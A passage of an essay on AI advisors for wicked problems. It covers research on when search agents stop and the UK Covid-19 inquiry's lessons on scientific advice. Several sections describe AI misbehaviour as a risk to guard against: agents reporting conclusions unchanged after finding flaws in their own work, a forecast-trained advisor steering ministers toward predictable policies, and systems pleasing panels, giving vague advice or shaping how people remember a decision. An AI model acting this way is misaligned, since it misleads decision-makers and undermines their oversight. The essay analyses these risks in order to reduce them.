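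The same experiment is relevant when analysis takes little effort. Small open models that were told their step limit mostly waited until the last step to answer. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit, these models roughly doubled their searches and did no better. They behaved much like a planner who works until the money runs out. Zhang and colleagues also set a penalty of 0.05 for each search, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer, which should have discouraged searches that weren't worth the penalty. The small models still waited until the last step, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of the evidence. A fixed rule worked better. After five useless results in a row, the software allowed the model only to answer. Claude Sonnet 5 partly followed the evidence without this rule, so stronger models may need such rules less.

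Other agents stop too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study in which trained search agents answered before gathering enough evidence in 76.5 per cent of runs. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, found that an agent using GPT-5.5 to improve a model of wildfires tended to settle on the first defensible result. They added a separate program that could send the agent back to work. They examined only a few runs, and in one the extra search produced no improvement and the agent kept the model it had started with.

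The most relevant evidence comes from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 800 research runs on 100 tasks. Seventy of the tasks were open-ended, with no score to show whether the agent was getting closer. In 82.5 per cent of all runs, the agent found a critical flaw in its own work but reported its conclusion unchanged. An AI judge classified the runs. It agreed well with human experts overall, but Fei and colleagues are less confident in its verdicts on this kind of failure. If the figure is roughly right, an agent's decision to finish is poor evidence that it has no serious doubts left.

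Researchers have proposed better stopping rules. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) describes a controller that stops an agent when new documents have added almost nothing for many rounds. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) describes a rule that lets an agent declare a task complete only when it has tied every required claim to evidence that a program can check. In one test, this rule led to no unsafe completions out of 288, compared with 252 for a system that relied on a critic.

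Both rules should work well on the parts of a wicked problem that have right answers. But an agent researching sea walls can run out of new documents about them without reading one about moving the town, and somebody has to list the required claims. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that access to search improved accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0 per cent on average, but made models 12.8 per cent worse at declining to answer questions that had no answer. An agent that looks for one document to settle a wicked problem may keep searching until its budget runs out.

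### Who should call a halt

This evidence favours a stopping rule that people set from outside the model. Who should set it depends on the advisor's job.

If the advisor optimises a stated measure, it can decide when to stop searching, for example when testing another thousand schemes raises the best score by less than 1 per cent. The council should decide whether the measure itself is good enough, because no score can show that.

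If the advisor lays out rival framings, its decision to stop affects the content of the analysis, because any framing it would have found next will be left out. It can report that the last two hundred comments contained nothing new, but the council should set the closing date, preferably before anyone has seen which framings the advisor found.

A public process needs an end date too, and the participants should agree on it before they know who is ahead. The advisor can warn that hardly any shift workers have taken part, but it should not extend the consultation on its own authority.

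An advisor that gives recommendations can also recommend when to decide. The committee should ask which finding would change the advice and how long that finding would take to get. If the advisor can't name one, the committee has little reason to wait. The committee should keep the final say, partly because delay harms some people more than others. The coastal town's figure of 10 a month is an average. A family whose kitchen floods every winter might put it at 50, and someone who lives on the hill might put it at zero.

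How carefully the council needs to choose the stopping point depends on whether it can undo the decision. In the sea wall example, acting at once was worth 60, while studying for a month was worth 75 minus 10, or 65, so the council should wait. Now suppose it could try one option, soon discover whether it was right, and switch if it was wrong, losing 20 in total. A wrong first choice would then be worth 80 instead of 0. On average, acting at once would be worth 92, and studying first would be worth 85 after subtracting 10 for the delay. The council should now start immediately and learn from the trial, even though it knows no more than it did before.

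For steps that are easy to reverse, such as temporary flood gates or a bus lane marked out with cones, a council could reasonably let an AI system judge when enough is known to begin. Building a barrier or demolishing a street is much harder to undo, so an elected body should first decide that the analysis is finished. The people who stand to lose most could have the right to one further inquiry, limited to one question and a fixed time so that it does not become a veto.

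Waiting can also have irreversible effects. If the sea destroys six houses while the town studies its options, no later decision will bring them back. People also disagree about what can be undone. A council can reopen the road by removing the cones, but a café that lost its customers during the trial may have closed for good. Before the trial begins, the council should ask the people affected what they could not recover.

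## Judging advice that has no final test: the case of pandemic policy

In March 2020 governments had days to decide whether to close schools and order people to stay at home. They could not undo the effects of a lockdown or a delay. People have argued ever since about whether the scientific advice was good, and they face two difficulties that Rittel and Webber described. The consequences are still emerging, for instance for children who missed months of school. And each country had only one attempt, so nobody can observe what would have happened if its government had acted differently. Anyone judging an AI advisor's performance in such a crisis would face the same difficulties.

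### One epidemic, four problems

People disagreed in 2020 about what the problem was. Four framings were common, and each came with its own measure.

| The problem | Main measure | Response it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals may run out of beds | Beds in use at the peak | Slow the spread enough to stay within capacity |
| The virus is killing people | Deaths from Covid-19 | Stop the spread early and firmly |
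| Restrictions harm liberty, schooling and livelihoods | Freedoms, school days and jobs lost | Few compulsory measures, and short ones |
| The old and frail face most of the danger | Infections among the most vulnerable | Protect them and restrict others less |

The British government's slogan in spring 2020, "Stay Home, Protect the NHS, Save Lives", treated protecting hospitals and saving lives as one problem, but in care homes a policy could do the first without the second. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimated that the virus killed about 23 per cent of the care home residents who caught it, compared with about 1 per cent of infected people nationally. Many residents died without going to hospital, so counts of hospital beds did not include them. Hospitals also freed beds by sending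 patients to care homes, some without testing them first.

These deaths are the best argument for the fourth framing. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised the British and Scottish governments, argues in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided* that protecting the most vulnerable should have been the priority throughout. He favours "cocooning", making sure the people around a vulnerable person are free of the virus. Knock and colleagues found that halving contact between care home residents and the general population would have made little difference to deaths in the homes. This finding counts against relying on visiting rules, but it isn't evidence about Woolhouse's proposal, which depends on testing the people who come in.

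The third framing did not always favour doing less. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* modelled England's first wave with both the voluntary and the compulsory measures starting a week earlier. In the model, this cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. Someone who cared mainly about liberty and trusted the model could therefore have wanted the government to act sooner.

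### What ministers asked the scientists

Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into Britain's pandemic response. Her report on political decision-making came out in November 2025. Much of its chapter on advice concerns SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which met 105 times and drew on more than 350 scientists. One submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) defended SAGE by arguing that its role was to advise, and that elected politicians were responsible for balancing competing considerations.

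That division of labour requires politicians to say what they want. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, found that advisers often lacked clearly stated objectives and did not know which policies the government had ruled out. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, testified that his group was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he could not tell whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. In Wales, a scientist who asked about the strategy at his first meeting learned that it was essentially to reduce harm, and it never became clearer to him. openDemocracy's *Government’s pandemic modellers ‘weren’t given key policy information’* reports that Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, also testified that the government had withheld key information on health policy from the modellers.

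The models usually held people's behaviour constant unless a new rule changed it, but in reality people changed their habits a good deal, often unpredictably. The models also left out the economy, which was outside SAGE's remit. The Treasury was supposed to cover the economy, but it had no estimate of how many jobs or how much economic activity would be lost with a lockdown or without one. In September 2020 a briefing for the Chancellor called a proposed short lockdown "catastrophic" without analysing what would happen if the government rejected it. The next month the prime minister, Boris Johnson, was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis".

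So ministers had detailed estimates for the first two framings and very little for the third. A Treasury economist told the inquiry that a single model covering both the epidemic and the economy was unworkable. Hallett heard evidence that one was possible and wants the government to try. Even with such a model, someone would have to decide how to weigh lost school days against deaths.

Ministers also misread some scenarios, which estimate what would happen under stated conditions, as forecasts of what will happen. In autumn 2020 the government publicly used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown. When the outcome was milder, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers as if the scenarios had been predictions.

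SAGE's minutes recorded a consensus view and generally left out dissent. Woolhouse told the inquiry that this steers policy toward a particular course. Jonathan Van-Tam, then England's deputy chief medical officer, replied that a prime minister who heard a range of opinions would ask which one to listen to and end up relying on one person. Hallett judged that consensus had worked well on balance, but she wants future minutes to show how confident the group is and advisers to offer several options.

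### Twenty-three thousand deaths

In its best-known finding, the inquiry tried to say what better decisions would have achieved. Its executive summary said modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March, a week before the real one, would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000.

The figure comes from Knock and colleagues. Their model moves simulated people from susceptible to infected and then to recovery, hospital or death. They fitted it to records of deaths, tests, hospital patients and antibodies in donated blood, then ran it again with an earlier lockdown. Estimated deaths by 1 July fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95 per cent interval 15,900 to 38,400). If the model's assumptions are right and we hold the first figure fixed, an earlier lockdown would have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 people.

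In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* argued that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" in the summary overstated the certainty. The regulator had confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the simulation brought forward both the compulsory lockdown and the voluntary measures that the government had announced on 16 March. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary, Connah, conceded that "established" was too definitive. He pointed out that the main report used more careful language, that the published paper had not made clear that both sets of measures were moved, and that Hallett's conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence.

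The second objection matters more than Connah allowed, because critics of lockdown dispute how much the compulsory part added. UnHerd (2025) called the estimate "simply not credible", citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3 per cent on average. We can't infer from an average over many lockdowns what starting a week earlier would have done in England. If infections double every week, measures that start a week earlier face half as many infections, so a halving of deaths is not absurd. But a simulation that moves the advice and the order together can't isolate the order's share of the benefit.

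England provided one rough comparison. Knock and colleagues estimated that the epidemic in London and the South East began about two weeks earlier than in the rest of the country, so the national lockdown came at a later stage of the epidemic there. London's first-wave death rate was 96 per 100,000, compared with 86 nationally, even though Londoners are younger on average. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and London differs from the rest of England in many other ways. The comparison supports acting early but doesn't show how many lives locking down a week earlier would have saved.

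The estimate also stops on 1 July 2020. The total depends on the end date, and no fact about the virus determines which date to use. Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government also brought its autumn measures forward. In the middle of the second lockdown, each infected person was infecting 0.88 others on average, so the epidemic was shrinking. Without the immunity people had gained in the first wave, the figure would have been about 1.05, and the epidemic would probably have kept growing. Some of the people saved in spring might therefore have caught the virus in November. Others would have survived until the first vaccinations that December.

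Hallett's statement on the publication of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* refers to a government's "overarching duty to preserve life". Most people would accept that duty, but it also helps explain why the headline was deaths avoided rather than school days lost. Woolhouse noticed something similar in the hearings. Witness after witness argued that the lockdown came too late, but he heard surprisingly little about how to avoid one. Their agreement is good evidence about the lockdown's timing, which many of them had studied, but weaker evidence that timing was the right question to ask.

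### Scotland's four harms

Scotland framed the problem more broadly. In April 2020 its government adopted a framework of four harms: direct harm to health from the virus, other harms to health, harms to society and harms to the economy. The same assessment then covered deaths from Covid-19, delayed cancer operations and school closures. The framework became the main way of presenting economic advice to Scottish ministers.

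The framework arrived after the first lockdown, so it could not have influenced that decision, and it did not supply the missing evidence. Hallett found little substantive economic modelling in any of the four nations, and Scotland's main advisory group had no specialist in health economics or ethics. Nicola Sturgeon's chief of staff recalled that teams within the government did not always seem to hear one another on how economic and Covid harms interacted. The framework makes advice easier to criticise, because a reader can see which of its four categories is nearly empty, but it does not set how much one kind of harm should count against another.

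Sweden departed further from the British approach, keeping schools open for children under 16 and relying mostly on voluntary measures. Its official commission concluded in 2022 that this was broadly right, but that the government should have acted sooner and more firmly in early 2020. Both countries' inquiries found that their governments had been too slow, but neither finding shows which country had the better policy.

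### An AI advisor in March 2020

Nobody can rerun that month with an AI advisor in the room, so what follows is reasoning and not evidence.

An advisor that optimised a stated measure would have required ministers to choose one, such as hospital beds or deaths, and having to choose might have done some good. If they had chosen available hospital beds, the advisor could have recommended discharging patients into care homes and counted that as a success. If they had chosen deaths by July, it would have pressed for an immediate lockdown and ignored what happened in the autumn. Such an advisor can also overlook anything its measure leaves out, as the program in the simulated pandemic overlooked political consequences because nobody had told it about them.

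Laying out rival framings would have helped most with the mistake Edmunds described. An advisor doing this would have listed lockdown as an option in early March, whether or not it looked acceptable, along with cocooning and mass testing. The danger of this approach is delay. Medley estimated that reaching a consensus delayed SAGE by at most two days, but if infections double every four days, a two-day delay increases them by about 40 per cent. Ministers would also have had to compare the framings, and the government's chief scientific adviser noted at the time that Johnson struggled with the idea of doubling times. Woolhouse thinks it patronising to assume that several options would paralyse a policymaker. He may be right about most policymakers, though perhaps not about Johnson.

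A public process could hardly have finished in time, and the people with the most at stake, such as care home residents and schoolchildren, would have been among the hardest to include. The advisor could have deferred to elected ministers instead, but the modellers who held back on lockdown were already deferring, in a way, to their own guess about what ministers would accept. A public process would have been far more useful in 2019, when citizens could have discussed which services to protect first and what should trigger a change in policy.

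An advisor that gave recommendations might have been the fastest. England's first death came on 5 March. At a fatality rate of 1 per cent, one death suggests roughly 100 infections about three weeks earlier. If those doubled every four days, there would have been around 3,200 after twenty days. A good advisor could have done this calculation at once and recommended acting on it. But its estimate could have been badly wrong, because one death is very weak evidence and both the fatality rate and the doubling time were uncertain.

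Its worst effect might have been on accountability. Ministers used some version of "following the science" at 15 of 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett concluded that the phrase obscured their responsibility for their own decisions. "Following the AI" would obscure it more, because reporters cannot question a model about its conversation with the prime minister unless somebody publishes that conversation.

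### Scoring the forecasts

Some parts of the advice do have a test. An advisor can state a probability that hospitals will have more than 3,000 Covid patients in intensive care on a given date, and anyone can check. A common measure is the Brier score:

*score* = (*p* − *outcome*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, the scores reveal an advisor that misunderstands the epidemic or is overconfident.

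They reveal much less about its advice. If the advisor predicts one number of patients with a lockdown and another without, only one of the predictions can ever be tested. A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If an advisor predicts 5,000 patients and this persuades the government to act, the advisor will look as mistaken as the modellers did in autumn 2020.

A system trained on these scores could learn to prefer policies that make the future easy to predict. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that admissions will fall under a strict lockdown, but only 60 per cent sure under a looser plan that depends on how people behave. An honest forecaster's expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better, so it would expect about 0.05 for the lockdown and 0.24 for the looser plan. The system would score better by steering ministers towards the lockdown, even if the looser plan were wiser.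 A government can weaken this incentive by having one system advise and another forecast, and by letting somebody else choose the forecasting questions.

Covid-19 is a poor test of today's language models because their training data includes how it turned out. A model that recommends locking down on 16 March may be repeating the inquiry's findings. An invented epidemic, with its own fatality rate and politics, would be a fairer test.

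### Experts and opponents

A panel of experts can judge the advisor's reasoning instead of the result. It can catch an invented statistic, a neglected study or a conclusion that does not follow, and it can ask what the advisor could have known. The BBC reported that the inquiry found containment had failed by 12 March, but that scientists did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus had spread. That is a different failing from misreading available data. To avoid hindsight, the panel should see only documents from before the decision.

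Panel members share assumptions, though. One member of the modelling group told the inquiry that epidemiologists from two London institutions had dominated it, which made its advice less robust. A panel of their colleagues would probably have approved of that advice. An AI trained on a panel's ratings could learn to write what the members would have written, with the tone and caveats they expect. The same risk exists in planning, where Urban Planning Bench relied on a panel of five. A panel made up of an economist, a head teacher and a care home manager would be harder to please, especially if they scored the advice separately and nobody averaged their scores.

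People on opposing sides can catch a slant that experts miss. If lockdown's supporters and critics both think the advice described their concerns fairly, it probably did. The opposing sides also agree on some points. Woolhouse and Hallett disagree about a good deal, but both think earlier action might have made lockdown unnecessary and that governments should have done more for the people at greatest risk.

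An AI rewarded for such endorsements could become as vague as a group seeking consensus, giving advice such as "Act early and protect the vulnerable". One check is to give the advice to several officials separately and ask each what they would do. If one would close the schools and another would keep them open, people endorsed the advice because it was too vague to rule out either choice.

### Looking for what is missing

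Much of Hallett's chapter audits what ministers lacked when they made decisions. She found that lockdown models came late, that some economic estimates were never made, and that the minutes left out some minority views. This kind of audit suits a wicked problem because an auditor does not have to know the right policy to show that ministers chose without something they needed.

It does depend on records. At the end of May 2020, the government published the minutes of all SAGE's meetings to date, after outside scientists had set up a rival group partly in protest at SAGE's secrecy. Northern Ireland's equivalent body never published its minutes or even gave them to the ministers it was advising. Some of Wales's early public health advice has no complete record. An AI advisor could do much better, since software can save every draft and source, as long as the government keeps them and lets outsiders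 see them.

An AI trained on audits could learn to please auditors by mentioning everything, producing four hundred pages that cover each harm, group and dissenting view but that no minister would read. Important caveats could then go unread, as the inquiry's own report shows on a small scale. Its main text presented the 23,000 as an estimate of what "could have" happened, while the summary that most people read presented it as established. Auditors should therefore judge the pages that decision-makers read, and those pages should have a strict length limit.

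Auditors also miss problems that other people of their time miss. In 2020, few people would have marked an adviser down for neglecting a harm that nobody had yet noticed.

### Asking again in ten years

Later regret can reveal some of those harms. Researchers could ask ministers, pupils, café owners and bereaved families one, five and ten years later whether they wish the government had taken different advice. A pupil who did well in 2021 may find at 25 that she never caught up in mathematics, which no forecast score or panel from 2020 would have recorded.

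But regret also reflects luck and blame. People may regret a sound decision that ended badly, or approve of a reckless one if they did well under it. Their judgment depends on what they think would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Joanna Goodman, a co-founder of a bereaved families' group, told the inquiry that she struggled to grieve because she felt so strongly that a death in her family had not been inevitable. Her belief may well be correct, but a survey of regret would record it the same way if it were wrong, and could not include the people who died.

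Ten years is too long to wait for a training signal, so a developer would probably train an AI on predictions of what people will regret. The system might then learn to recommend whatever other countries are doing, because people blame a government less for a mistake that everyone made. Human advisers feel this pressure too. According to the BBC's account of the inquiry's findings, England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment. The system might also favour policies whose harms nobody can trace back to a decision, such as a cancer found eight months late, over policies that lead to deaths reported on the evening news. If the system talked to people every day for ten years, it could also influence how they remembered the choice.

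A government can make all of this harder by withholding some of its evaluations from the developer. If an advisor is trained on forecast scores and panel ratings, the government could also have it audited by people who change their questions each time, and keep the results out of its training. The developer will want those results because they would show how to improve the system, but once it trains on them, the government will need new auditors.
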